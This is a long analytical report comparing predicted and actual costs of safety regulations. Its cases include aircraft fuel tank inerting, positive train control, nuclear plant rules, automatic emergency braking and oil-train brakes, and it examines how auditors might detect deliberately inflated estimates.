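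NHTSA expected net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Adding back the $354 million cost and dividing by 15.5 million vehicles suggests the rule would break even at a cost of roughly $400 to $490 per vehicle. Benefits would easily exceed costs if every vehicle cost $200 to upgrade, the bottom of the carmakers' range. If one vehicle in ten cost $4,200 and the rest $200, the average would be $600 and costs would exceed benefits. The share of vehicles near the top of the range matters more than the range itself. NHTSA complained that commenters on its proposal had not supplied such figures.

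Since then, the argument has been more about feasibility than price. The Alliance sued in January 2025, arguing that available technology could not meet the standard. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court paused the case the next month while the new Trump administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying major manufacturers' deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

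The test results cast some doubt on NHTSA's earlier view that most manufacturers could comply cheaply by tuning existing systems. They don't show that the carmakers' cost estimates were right, since companies had little reason to spend heavily on meeting a standard that might change. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the delay, and the lawsuit is pending.

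## Fuel tank inerting, cockpit alerts and collision warnings in aviation

Aviation regulators adopted a fuel tank safety requirement that experts had earlier rejected as too expensive. On 17 July 1996, the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded soon after take-off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks.

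One way to protect fuel tanks is inerting, which replaces some of the oxygen above the fuel with nitrogen so that a spark cannot set off an explosion. Estimates of its cost fell from about $20 billion to about $1 billion in ten years. Most of that drop came from less demanding proposals rather than from correcting an overestimate.

### Two advisory reports

The FAA first asked a committee of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots how to prevent fuel tank explosions. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) put the cost of either onboard inerting or filling tanks with foam at $20 billion or more over ten years. The FAA initially estimated that future explosions would cost $2 billion over the same period. Blowing cool air around the tanks would have cost $3.5 billion, also more than the explosions.

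A second group spent a year on inerting alone. About 70 experts put in more than 50,000 hours, under co-chairs from Boeing and British Airways. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) compared four main options for the world's airliners from 2005 to 2020. Three covered only heated centre tanks, which sit above air-conditioning equipment that warms the fuel. The group estimated that vapour in these tanks was flammable for 24% to 36% of operating time, compared with 2% to 4% for the main wing tanks of the same aircraft.

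| Option | Tanks | Cost | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supplied by the airport | Heated centre tanks | $10.4 billion | $245 million | 42 |
| Onboard equipment used only on the ground | Heated centre tanks | $11.6 billion | $219 million | 53 |
| Reduced onboard system used in flight | Heated centre tanks | $9.9 billion | $257 million | 39 |
| Full onboard system used in flight | All tanks | $20.8 billion | $441 million | 47 |

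The group concluded that none of the options was practical. The onboard systems needed more compressed air from the engines than most aircraft could spare, and sometimes more electricity. They were also bulky and broke down often.

Several assumptions affected these results. The group counted a tank as inert only if the gas above the fuel contained less than 10% oxygen. It discounted costs and benefits at 7% a year and valued each death prevented at $2.7 million. It also assumed that airlines would finish fitting the equipment in early 2015, so the study period included only six years with the whole fleet protected. A longer period would have spread installation costs over more years of benefit.

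Other assumptions made inerting look cheaper or safer. The group left out the cost of overhauling components because it had too little data, and it assumed that faulty equipment would never cause a cancelled flight. It also left out deaths from nitrogen suffocating workers in confined spaces. A rough extrapolation suggested that 24 to 81 workers might die this way by 2020, compared with 132 to 253 lives saved, though the group said it lacked the expertise to assess this risk with confidence.

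The most uncertain assumption concerned SFAR 88, a 2001 FAA rule that required manufacturers to find and remove possible sources of sparks. Most of the group thought it reasonable to assume that this would prevent 75% of explosions, leaving 25% for inerting. If SFAR 88 prevented only half, the benefits of inerting would at most double. The cheapest option would still cost about 19 times its benefits, so inerting was unlikely to be required unless it became much cheaper.

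### The simpler system

It did so quickly. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's own engineers had demonstrated a prototype weighing 73 kg, "confounding earlier studies". They tested it on the ground in a retired 747 in 2002, and later in flight.

Cavage and Morrison describe the inerting system in *Development and Testing of the FAA Simplified Fuel Tank Inerting System*. It takes some of the hot compressed air that the engines already supply to other aircraft systems, cools it to about 180°F (82°C), filters it and passes it through bundles of hollow fibres. Oxygen escapes through the fibre walls more readily than nitrogen, so the gas that reaches the far end and flows into the tank is mostly nitrogen. Because the air arrives under pressure, the system needs no compressors.

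The fibres produce purer nitrogen when the gas flows slowly, so the engineers used two settings. For most of the flight, a slow flow containing about 5% oxygen gradually lowers the oxygen level in the tank. During descent, rising air pressure pushes outside air in through the tank's vents, so the system switches to a faster flow containing about 11% oxygen to keep some of that air out.

The engineers also raised the permitted oxygen level from 10% to 12%. Scale tests with fuel vapour and various ignition sources had shown no reaction with a measurable pressure rise below 12%, so the change was not simply a concession on safety. John Hickey, who directed the FAA's aircraft certification service, said in Air & Space Magazine's *Safer Fuel Tanks* that people had assumed they needed the military's level of about 9%, and he credited the breakthrough to "challenging assumptions".

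A simple calculation shows how much the higher limit helps. If gas with an oxygen share y mixes perfectly with the air in a tank, the oxygen share after pumping in V times the volume of the space above the fuel is

x = y + (0.21 − y) × e^(−V)

With gas containing 5% oxygen, lowering a tank to 10% oxygen takes 1.16 tank volumes of gas, while lowering it to 12% takes 0.83, or 29% less. The higher limit also made the fast setting more useful, because gas with 11% oxygen can bring a tank below 12% but never below 10%. The benefit of the new design therefore depended partly on the looser limit.

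Cavage and Morrison report that the prototype still needed an operator to adjust the temperature and switch the flow by hand, that it used more engine air than expected in some tests, and that its output varied from day to day. But it was convincing enough that Boeing planned flight tests of an inerting system on a 747-400. According to Norris and Learmount, this was almost two years after the FAA had ruled out such a system on cost-benefit grounds.

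### How $20 billion became $1 billion

The FAA issued its rule in July 2008. *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (FAA, 2008) describes inerting technology as "vastly cheaper than originally thought". FlightGlobal reported a total cost of $1 billion over 35 years and contrasted it with the earlier figure of about $20 billion.

Those two figures are for very different requirements. The 2001 group's cost estimates for smaller fleets show how much of the difference comes from scope.

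| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Full onboard system, all tanks, world fleet | $20.8 billion |
| Reduced onboard system, heated centre tanks only, world fleet | $9.9 billion |
| The same, passenger aircraft only | $8.4 billion |
| The same, American operators only | $3.2 billion |
| The 2008 rule | About $1 billion |

Of the $19.8 billion difference, $17.6 billion comes from a looser safety target and a narrower estimate, not from new technology. The wing tanks no longer need protection, and the reduced system doesn't keep the centre tanks inert all the time. The estimate also leaves out cargo aircraft and foreign airlines, although their costs still exist.

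The last drop, from $3.2 billion to $1 billion, includes the saving from the new design. The $3.2 billion is a present value, and the same costs come to $6.3 billion before discounting. The estimate therefore fell to about a third if the $1 billion is also a present value, or to about a sixth if it is undiscounted.

But a looser target also explains part of this step. The 2001 group expected its reduced system to leave centre tanks flammable for 0.3% to 0.9% of operating time. The rule the FAA proposed in 2005 allowed up to 3% for such tanks. According to Defense Daily's *Hunt for ignition sources does not eliminate dangerous vapors*, the FAA's prototype did not make enough nitrogen to inert all the tanks, or to keep them inert during descent. The final rule also dropped the requirement to design retrofit kits for aircraft built before 1992. These changes and the higher oxygen limit make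 it impossible to say exactly how much the new design saved.

Lowering the target only slightly reduced the protection for heated centre tanks. On the 2001 figures, a small airliner's centre tank was flammable for 31% of operating time. Cutting that to 3% removes 90% of the exposure, compared with 99% for a cut to 0.3%. Removing the last nine percentage points was evidently expensive, and the first estimates included that cost without listing it separately.

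Some of the expensive assumptions came from the FAA, not industry. The FAA gave the 2001 group a 10% oxygen limit and described a full system that kept every tank inert throughout normal flight. It allowed the group to use a different limit if it could produce data to support one, but the group kept 10%. That may have been a missed opportunity, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted a high cost estimate.

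### Industry's objections to the 2008 rule

By 2008, the airlines were arguing more about whether the equipment would prevent any accidents than about its price. The Air Transport Association's *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley, Administrator, Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2008) presented their case to the White House office that reviews rules. According to the briefing, the FAA's own base case put costs at $814 million and benefits at $507 million. For small airliners such as the 737, the benefit was only 54 cents per dollar spent.

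The airlines thought even those benefit estimates were too high, for two reasons. One was that they calculated a lower accident rate. When the FAA proposed the rule, it assumed one explosion per 60 million flight hours in aircraft with heated centre tanks. The airlines counted three explosions in 420 million hours, or one per 140 million. The FAA changed its estimate to one per 100 million, the rate Boeing had suggested. It rejected the airlines' figure because many of the accident-free hours came after 1996, when operators had already begun removing sources of sparks.

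The other reason was SFAR 88, which the airlines said would prevent 90% of explosions, while the FAA assumed 50%. Both cited Sandia National Laboratories. The Air Transport Association said Sandia had found a tenfold reduction in risk, but the FAA said Sandia had judged 50% reasonable and 75% overly optimistic.

This disagreement mattered more than any plausible error in the cost. If SFAR 88 prevents 90% of explosions instead of 50%, inerting can prevent only a fifth as many, and its benefits fall from $507 million to about $100 million. Using the airlines' accident rate as well reduces the benefits to about $72 million, or 9 cents per dollar spent.

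The FAA had some good evidence that removing sparks would not be enough. After manufacturers finished their SFAR 88 reviews, it learned of a loose screw that could cause sparks in Airbus A320 fuel pumps, and of a Boeing 777 that had flown for over 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well. In 2006, a wing tank exploded on a Boeing 727 in Bangalore after engineers had modified the wiring to prevent such an explosion. The reviews had missed all three problems, so their list of hazards was incomplete, but these cases can't establish whether the right figure was 50% or 75%.

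The airlines also called the 3% target a "performance compromise" designed around one kind of accident. Airbus and a European airline association argued that newer flammability data showed a smaller safety gain than the tenfold improvement the FAA intended. So opponents could argue that the same target that made inerting affordable also made it too limited to justify its cost.

### What the forecasts leave open

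The $20 billion and $1 billion figures are both estimates, so comparing them shows how much the estimate changed but not which one was accurate. Judging their accuracy would require the actual costs from airlines' accounts, including installation, maintenance and the extra fuel burned to carry the equipment.

FlightGlobal reported that the 2008 forecast for retrofits was $150,000 to $400,000 per aircraft and $435 million in total for as many as 2,730 aircraft. That averages about $159,000 per aircraft, close to the bottom of the range. If every aircraft had cost $400,000, the total would have been nearly $1.1 billion. The low average could reflect discounting, or an expectation that airlines would retire some aircraft instead of modifying them, but the total allowed for few expensive installations.

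Boeing had promised to fit inerting systems to all its new aircraft whether or not the FAA adopted the rule. The FAA still counted these aircraft in the rule's costs and benefits because airlines could have switched the systems off. If most airlines would have left them on, this choice raised the cost estimate by including money that Boeing and its customers would have spent anyway.

Regulators revived inerting because it had become cheaper. It is therefore a poor guide to the other ideas that advisers dismissed at the time, such as less flammable jet fuel, which had an estimated cost of $15 billion for the United States and $60 billion for the rest of the world.

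### Cockpit alerts on the 737 MAX

A high cost estimate delayed an inerting requirement, and another helped excuse the Boeing 737 MAX from parts of an existing FAA rule on crew alerts. The rule covers how warnings reach pilots, and requires designers to limit false alerts and let pilots silence them. The FAA granted the exception in 2014, after Boeing put the cost of full compliance above $10 billion. American certification law allows such exceptions for new versions of old designs if compliance would be impractical.

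The $10 billion included both pilot retraining and new equipment. Retraining would have been expensive largely because Boeing was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, so the estimate depended on a commercial decision as well as on engineering. Such retraining costs can be real, but an auditor would want them listed separately from the hardware costs.

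Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off false stall warnings that the pilots could not easily stop. In December 2022, Congress required an additional source of data on the wing's angle to the airflow and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, rather than requiring the MAX to meet the full alerting rule. Airlines must have both changes on existing MAX aircraft within three years of the FAA certifying the largest version, the MAX 10. It was still awaiting certification at the start of 2026.

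The cost of the 2022 changes cannot test Boeing's estimate, because the two cover different work. Even if the changes prove very cheap, full compliance might still have cost $10 billion. A low figure would show only that regulators in 2014 could have asked for part of the protection at a fraction of the cost. As with inerting, the estimate for the whole package did not show what its cheapest useful part would cost.

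### Receiving signals from nearby aircraft

Since 2020, aircraft in most of the busiest American airspace have had to broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. A current dispute is whether to also require ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB has long recommended this requirement, but the FAA has not adopted it.

The argument became urgent after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. In December 2025, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, under which any aircraft required to broadcast its position would also have to receive such signals. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, argued that this was affordable, citing a cost of about $50,000 per aircraft for American Airlines' Airbus A321s. The Defense Department withdrew its support for the bill in February 2026, citing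 unresolved costs and security risks. The House then voted 264 to 133 in favour, short of the two-thirds majority required under its fast-track procedure.

The $50,000 figure comes from an airline that chose to install the equipment, so it is better evidence than a forecast. But it applies to one modern type of aircraft, and older aircraft may need new displays or computers. As with automatic braking, the total depends heavily on how many aircraft are expensive to equip. Fitting 5,000 aircraft at $50,000 each would cost $250 million, but if a fifth of them cost $500,000 each instead, the total would be $700 million.

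## Safety measures that cost more than predicted

Some safety requirements have cost much more than regulators predicted. Harrington and colleagues found examples, as did the Office of Management and Budget, but the most striking ones come from nuclear plants and railways, where engineers had to fit new systems to old equipment. Transport projects also tend to exceed their cost estimates, which Bent Flyvbjerg attributes to deception by their sponsors.

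### What nuclear plants spent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and estimates the cost of new rules for them. In 2013, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, compared the NRC's estimates for three rules with spending at some plants and reported that the plants had spent more. *Summary of September 19, 2013, Public Meeting on Cumulative Effects of Regulation* (Inverso, 2013) records how the NRC and the industry explained the extra cost.

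| Rule | Plants studied | Industry's explanation | NRC staff's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | 5 reactors | The rule required a great deal of documentation, and plants spent $10.5 million on average | The rule was voluntary, and some costs may be double-counted |
| Security | 12 sites | Sites complied in different ways | The extra cost probably came from safeguards requirements |
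| Worker fatigue | 7 reactors at 2 companies | Compulsory days off cost $1–2 million per outage | No objection recorded |

A representative of Entergy, which runs nuclear plants, said that estimated and actual costs differed by "orders of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten or more.

The fatigue rule gives some support to the claim of a large underestimate. It was part of a wider rule on workers' fitness for duty, which the NRC expected to cost $481 million, according to American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation. That is about $4.6 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. Reactors shut down to refuel every 18 months to two years. If the days off cost $1–2 million per outage, they would cost a reactor $5–14 million over 20 years, discounted at 7%. If these two companies were typical, the days off cost up to three times the forecast for the whole rule.

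These cases may not have been typical. NRC's *Subpart I*, its analysis of the fatigue provisions, warned that its figures were averages and that some programmes would cost much more or much less. Plants volunteered for the case studies, and those with the largest overruns had the most reason to volunteer. The industry wanted the NRC to impose fewer new requirements, and the companies kept the details of their costs confidential.

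The fire protection figure also has a baseline problem. The rule offered plants an alternative way to meet fire safety requirements, so its cost should exclude whatever they would have spent on the usual method. An NRC official thought about half the money had gone to contractors who calculate the probability of accidents. If a plant also used those calculations for other purposes, only part of that expense was a cost of the fire rule.

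### An unreliable estimate for filtered vents

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, NRC staff proposed filters for the vents that release pressure from certain reactors in an emergency. They estimated that the filters would cost $15–20 million per reactor, while industry representatives said the cost could be two to three times as much. The staff found that the benefits they could quantify were smaller than the cost, but recommended the filters because of other benefits, such as an extra layer of protection. The commissioners declined to order them, and in 2015 ended work on a rule that might have required them.

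GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2014) judged the staff's estimate unreliable. The staff had sensibly started from the actual costs of filters at foreign plants, but they checked the result only with a "back of the envelope" calculation and didn't test how it would change under different assumptions or get an independent estimate. The staff replied that GAO had designed its criteria for projects an agency pays for and manages itself, and that plant owners might withhold the confidential data a better estimate would need.

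Senator David Vitter said the review confirmed that the NRC's estimates were "egregiously off target from the actual costs", according to The Hill's *GAO faults nuke regulator's cost-benefit analysis*. The GAO review could not have confirmed this, because no American reactor of this type had installed the filters and GAO had no actual costs to compare. Poor estimating methods don't show whether an estimate was too high, too low or accurate.

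The NRC accepted that its estimates needed to be more accurate. In *Regulatory Gap Analysis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Regulations, Guidance*, Satorius (2014) told the commissioners that the staff would revise their methods in two phases. The problem was partly a shortage of people. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Regulatory Analysis Process* (2015) found that the two offices responsible for these analyses had one experienced cost estimator each, one of whom was eligible to retire, and their handbook dated from 1997.

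New draft guidance, including the NRC's *Cost Estimating and Best Practices*, adopted much of what GAO had recommended and encouraged staff to collect data on past costs. In at least one later analysis, NRC staff checked their figures against an independent estimate. But GAO reports that the NRC had not issued its final procedures by May 2026, more than eleven years after the review.

### Positive train control

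Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that is going too fast or about to enter track without permission. Congress required it on many American main lines in 2008, a month after a commuter train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles, killing 25 people.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, had to write the detailed rule. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) reports that the FRA estimated the cost over 20 years at $13.2 billion, discounted at 3%, or $9.5 billion at 7%. The FRA expected safety benefits of $674 million or $440 million at the same rates, so the estimated cost was about 20 times the expected safety benefits. The requirement would have failed a simple cost-benefit test, but Congress had already made the decision.

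The industry's estimate was similar. The Association of American Railroads expected freight railroads to spend $10–14 billion over 20 years to install and maintain the system, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OIRA Releases Positive Train Control Rule* (2011).

When the system became fully operational at the end of 2020, freight railroads had reported spending roughly $11 billion to develop and install it. Commuter railroads expected to spend more than $3.5 billion, METRO Magazine reported, and had spent about $1.5 billion of that by October 2016. The freight railroads' reported spending and the commuter railroads' expected spending total about $14.5 billion, which seems close to the FRA's $13.2 billion.

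But those two figures cover different things. In the FRA's published breakdown, $8.4 billion of the $13.2 billion was for maintenance and $4.8 billion was for development and installation. The $14.5 billion covers only development and installation. The $14.5 billion is also in the prices of the years when railroads spent the money, while the FRA's figure is discounted and in 2009 prices.

For simplicity, this comparison assumes that railroads spent all the money in 2015. Removing about 10% for inflation since 2009 lowers the $14.5 billion to $13.2 billion, and discounting that by six years at 3% lowers it to $11 billion. Measured the same way as the FRA's estimate, installation therefore cost about 2.3 times what the FRA had predicted. Even excluding commuter railroads, it cost about 75% more than the FRA's estimate for the whole industry.

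| FRA basis (2009 prices, discounted at 3%) | Estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Development and installation | $4.8 billion | About $11 billion |
| Maintenance over 20 years | $8.4 billion | Not yet known |
| Total if the maintenance estimate is right | $13.2 billion | About $19 billion |

Maintenance costs could still make the total look better or worse. Commuter railroads expected to spend an extra $100 million a year on maintenance. In *Positive Train Control Costs*, a survey answered by 26 of the 29 public commuter agencies covered by the mandate, GAO asked what difficulties they had estimating these costs.

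The requirement also became less demanding after the FRA made its estimate, so a broader requirement can't explain the overrun. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) dropped some of the conditions railroads had to meet to leave certain lines unequipped. GAO noted that the agency expected this to reduce spending on equipment beside the track and in locomotives.

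The main weakness of this evidence is that the railroads measured the cost themselves. The Surface Transportation Board's *Reporting Requirements for Positive Train Control Expenses and Investments* (2013) made the large freight railroads report this spending separately, which makes it easier to find, but the figures are still their own. Freight railroads wanted later deadlines and commuter railroads wanted public money, so both had reason to count other signalling work as part of the mandate. However, the FRA's installation estimate could be right only if the railroads had reported more than double the true cost.

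### Overruns on roads, railways and bridges

Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl collected the best-known evidence of underestimated costs. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), they compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices. They used each project's estimate at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation.

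| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Chance can't explain this, because the standard error of the overall average is only about 2.4 percentage points.

The three researchers argued that honest mistakes can't explain the overruns either. If forecasters were just inaccurate, they should overestimate costs as well as underestimate them, and if they were inexperienced or had poor methods, they should improve. But overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters understate costs to get projects approved, and called this lying.

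Honest forecasters could still consistently underestimate costs, partly because of the winner's curse. They may also forecast the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost if a few projects go badly wrong. Suppose costs follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and vary as much relative to their average as in Flyvbjerg's data. Forecasts of the most likely cost would then be too low for about 62% of projects, and the average overrun would be 14%. Flyvbjerg found an average overrun twice as large, and a much higher share of projects, 86%, cost more than forecast.

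Scope growth is another possible cause. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, objected in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's method compares the final cost with an early estimate, although planners often change a project after that estimate. A city that adds two stations to a railway will pay more than it planned even if the original estimate was accurate. But a promoter can also keep the early estimate low by leaving out stations that everyone knows the city will need.

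Flyvbjerg had less to gain from high final costs than the nuclear plant owners or railroads did, since he neither built nor paid for the projects. But he depended on project managers for data, and managers of the worst projects may have been less willing to share it, which would make his average overruns too low. His results became the basis for reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate using the errors in past estimates of similar projects.

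### Do errors follow the estimator's interest?

If estimators bias their figures to get the outcome they want, we would expect sponsors and regulators to underestimate costs and opponents to overestimate them. The cases so far only partly fit this pattern.

| Estimator | Outcome it presumably wanted | Error that would help | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters of transport projects | Approval | Too low | Too low |
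| NRC, three nuclear rules | Adoption | Too low | Too low, according to industry |
| EPA and OSHA, total costs | Adoption | Too low | More often too high |
| Carmakers, airbags | Rejection | Too high | Mostly too high |
| Freight railroads, train control | A weaker or later mandate | Too high | Probably too low |

The most surprising case is the freight railroads, which complained about the mandate but still seem to have underestimated its cost, perhaps because they didn't yet know how hard the system would be to build. Their association expected installation and 20 years of maintenance to cost at most $14 billion, but installation alone cost about $11 billion.

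Three of the five errors would have helped the estimator. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least three would do so half the time. These few famous cases therefore prove little, and they are too small and selective a sample for a real test. The table omits the FRA because a low estimate would have gained it little. Congress had already imposed the requirement, and the FRA openly reported that its costs would far exceed its benefits. The FRA's underestimate looks more like a mistake about new technology than an attempt to mislead.

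### Why these systems were expensive

Fitting equipment to existing plants and railways often costs more than estimated. Engineers have to work around old equipment, and they must either shut the plant or line during installation or keep it running while they work. Much of the work is also custom engineering, so manufacturers can't spread its cost over many units.

Building few units also limits how much costs can fall with experience. If 64 reactors all used the same design, cumulative output would double six times between the first and the last. If costs fell 7% with each doubling, the last reactor would cost about 35% less than the first. If each design were used for only two reactors, its output would double once, and the second reactor would cost 7% less than the first. Documentation and safety analysis may become cheaper even more slowly, because each plant needs its own.

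Positive train control also required one railroad's locomotives to work with the equipment on another's track. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of railroads, from 21 pairs among seven railroads to 780 among 40, though many pairs never share track. An estimate that adds up the price of radios, computers and trackside equipment can easily leave out the cost of making different railroads' systems work together.

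By contrast, mass production can hold down the cost of meeting stricter standards. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported in Access Magazine that emission controls added roughly $1,000 to the price of a new car in the early 2000s, about the same as in the early 1980s, although the standards had become far stricter. Carmakers could redesign parts for each new model and spread the engineering cost over large production runs. But the high-mounted brake light, also mass-produced, cost more than NHTSA predicted.

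Retrofits do not always cost more than expected, either. Vinyl chloride plants were existing factories with specialised equipment, yet they met OSHA's limit for far less than its consultant had predicted. They had to keep exposure under the limit and could change their production process to do it. Railroads, by contrast, had to install a particular kind of system that worked with other railroads' systems, and the nuclear fatigue rule required specific days off. When a rule prescribes the method this closely, firms have less room to find a cheaper one.

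## Evidence of deliberate inflation

Unless a memo or testimony shows that an estimator expected a lower cost than they reported, outsiders have to rely on circumstantial signs of inflation, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A firm gives different figures to different audiences | The figures cover different years, production volumes or parts of the work | Both figures converted to the same basis |
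| Assumptions change without a technical reason | The firm's business plans changed | Dated working papers |
| The estimate collapses once the requirement is certain | Engineers started looking for a cheaper method only then | Evidence that the firm already knew of the cheaper method |
| Suppliers quote far less | They want the order, or are pricing only the part | A binding offer for the whole job |

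Suppose a carmaker tells the regulator that a warning sensor will cost $84 million a year, but tells its shareholders $49 million. The difference could arise because the first figure assumes short production runs and the second assumes long ones. If both assumed long runs, the difference would be much harder to explain.

Assumptions can also change for commercial reasons. For example, part of Boeing's $10 billion figure for the 737 MAX was based on marketing plans. Other changes remain unexplained, such as the increase of about 25% in Ford's airbag price in the leaked 1979 memo.

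Estimates can be far too high even when the estimator had no reason to exaggerate. For example, OSHA's own consultant overestimated the cost of the vinyl chloride limit about fourfold. Low quotes from suppliers aren't a reliable benchmark, since the price that airbag suppliers forecast for mass production seems to have been too low.

Bayes' rule shows how much each sign should change an auditor's mind:

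odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if inflated ÷ chance of the sign if honest)

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that an estimate was inflated. If 80% of inflated estimates collapse later, but so do 50% of honest ones, a collapse raises the probability only to 41%. Now suppose the auditor finds a lower private figure for exactly the same work, which exists for 40% of inflated estimates and 2% of honest ones. That raises the probability from 30% to 90%. (All these percentages are invented.)

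An auditor also shouldn't count supplier quotes below the estimate and a later sharp drop in the estimate as separate evidence of inflation, because both can happen when engineers overlooked a cheap method.

### Ford's fuel-fire memo

A 1973 Ford memo is the best-known document in any dispute over safety costs. It compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in crashes with the value of avoiding the resulting deaths, injuries and damage.

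| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from burns | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing the vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

People suing Ford over a fire in a Pinto, a small car with a vulnerable fuel tank, gave the memo to the magazine *Mother Jones*, which wrote about it in August 1977. Many people came to believe Ford had privately calculated that compensating burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto.

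Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected this account in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo was about American vehicles in general and about rollovers, while the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. The memo did not discuss legal liability. Ford wrote it for regulators, and put a value on human life because the regulators did. Schwartz still thought the jury's verdict against Ford in the Pinto case was plausible.

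His correction also matters for the question of inflation, because it means Ford prepared the memo's $11 figure for a regulator, and a firm might inflate such a figure. A private calculation would have been good evidence of what Ford really expected to pay. Testing whether Ford inflated the figure would require comparing it with Ford's internal estimate for the same changes.

The changes would have passed a cost-benefit test only if they cost less than $3.96 per vehicle, so Ford's $11 estimate would have had to be almost three times the true cost to affect the result. The value placed on a life mattered more. By 2017, the Department of Transportation was using $9.6 million per death, or about $1.7 million in early-1970s prices. At that value, preventing 180 deaths would have been worth about $300 million, more than twice Ford's estimate of the cost.

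### The brakes on oil trains

A more recent dispute was over an estimate of benefits. Conventional train brakes engage one car after another as a change in air pressure travels down the train. Electronically controlled pneumatic brakes act on every car at once, so the train stops sooner and fewer cars derail. In 2015, after a series of oil-train accidents, including one that killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, the US Department of Transportation required these brakes on long trains carrying flammable liquids at more than 30 miles per hour.

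Seven months later, Congress told the department to redo its analysis and to repeal the requirement unless the benefits exceeded the costs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Braking* (2017) gives the old and new figures, which cover 20 years and are discounted here at 7%.

| | 2015 analysis | 2017, low traffic | 2017, high traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $492 million | $376 million | $492 million |
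| Benefits | $470–613 million | $131 million | $198 million |

The department repealed the requirement in September 2018. That December, the Associated Press found that the department's economists had left out the most common type of derailment, in which burning fuel damages property but causes no mass casualties. According to the AP story, which The Salt Lake Tribune published as *The Trump administration miscalculated benefit of better brakes on trains carrying explosive* (2018), the brakes would have prevented $48 million to $117 million of such damage. That is about as much as all the accident damage the department had counted.

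A department spokesman said the omission was unintentional, promised a correction and said the repeal would stand because costs were still higher than benefits. The published figures support his claim about costs and benefits. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (2018), the agency within the department that issued the repeal, calculated both for three levels of traffic at two discount rates. Costs exceeded benefits by at least $164 million in every case, so adding the full $117 million to the benefits still leaves costs at least $47 million higher. The lowest corrected gap that the Associated Press reported was $63 million.

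The omission helped the side that wanted repeal, which is weak evidence that it was deliberate. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help either side, finding one that helps the estimator at most doubles the odds that it was deliberate. An auditor who started out thinking there was a 10% chance of this would raise it to 18% at most. The department had also published its estimates of the damage from ordinary derailments in the same analysis, so the omission looks more like a slip than concealment. Its estimate of the cost of the brakes also fell or stayed about the same.

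Lower traffic forecasts affected the result much more than the omission did, and the department had a technical reason to lower them. In 2015, it expected crude oil traffic to peak at about a million carloads a year. In 2017, its low forecast was a constant 417,000 a year. Actual traffic had fallen from 540,000 carloads in 2014 to about 210,000 in 2017, so even the low forecast was about twice the 2017 level.

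Environmental groups objected that traffic was growing again by the time of the repeal, and in October 2018 they filed an administrative appeal asking for a new analysis. Earthjustice complained in *Failure to Act on Pending Administrative Appeal of Trump Administration Rule Repealing* (2023) that the department had still not answered, although its regulations required a response within 90 days. Ignoring the appeal left the objection untested, but it doesn't show that the department had rigged the forecasts.

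Another cost estimate limited the evidence about how well the brakes worked. Congress wanted the National Academy of Sciences to arrange emergency braking tests with trains of at least 70 tank cars. The Academy declined, citing a preliminary estimate of more than $100 million and a schedule it thought unrealistic. The estimate came from the Association of American Railroads, whose industry was lobbying against the requirement. The department ran smaller tests and computer simulations instead, so there is no actual cost to compare with the estimate.

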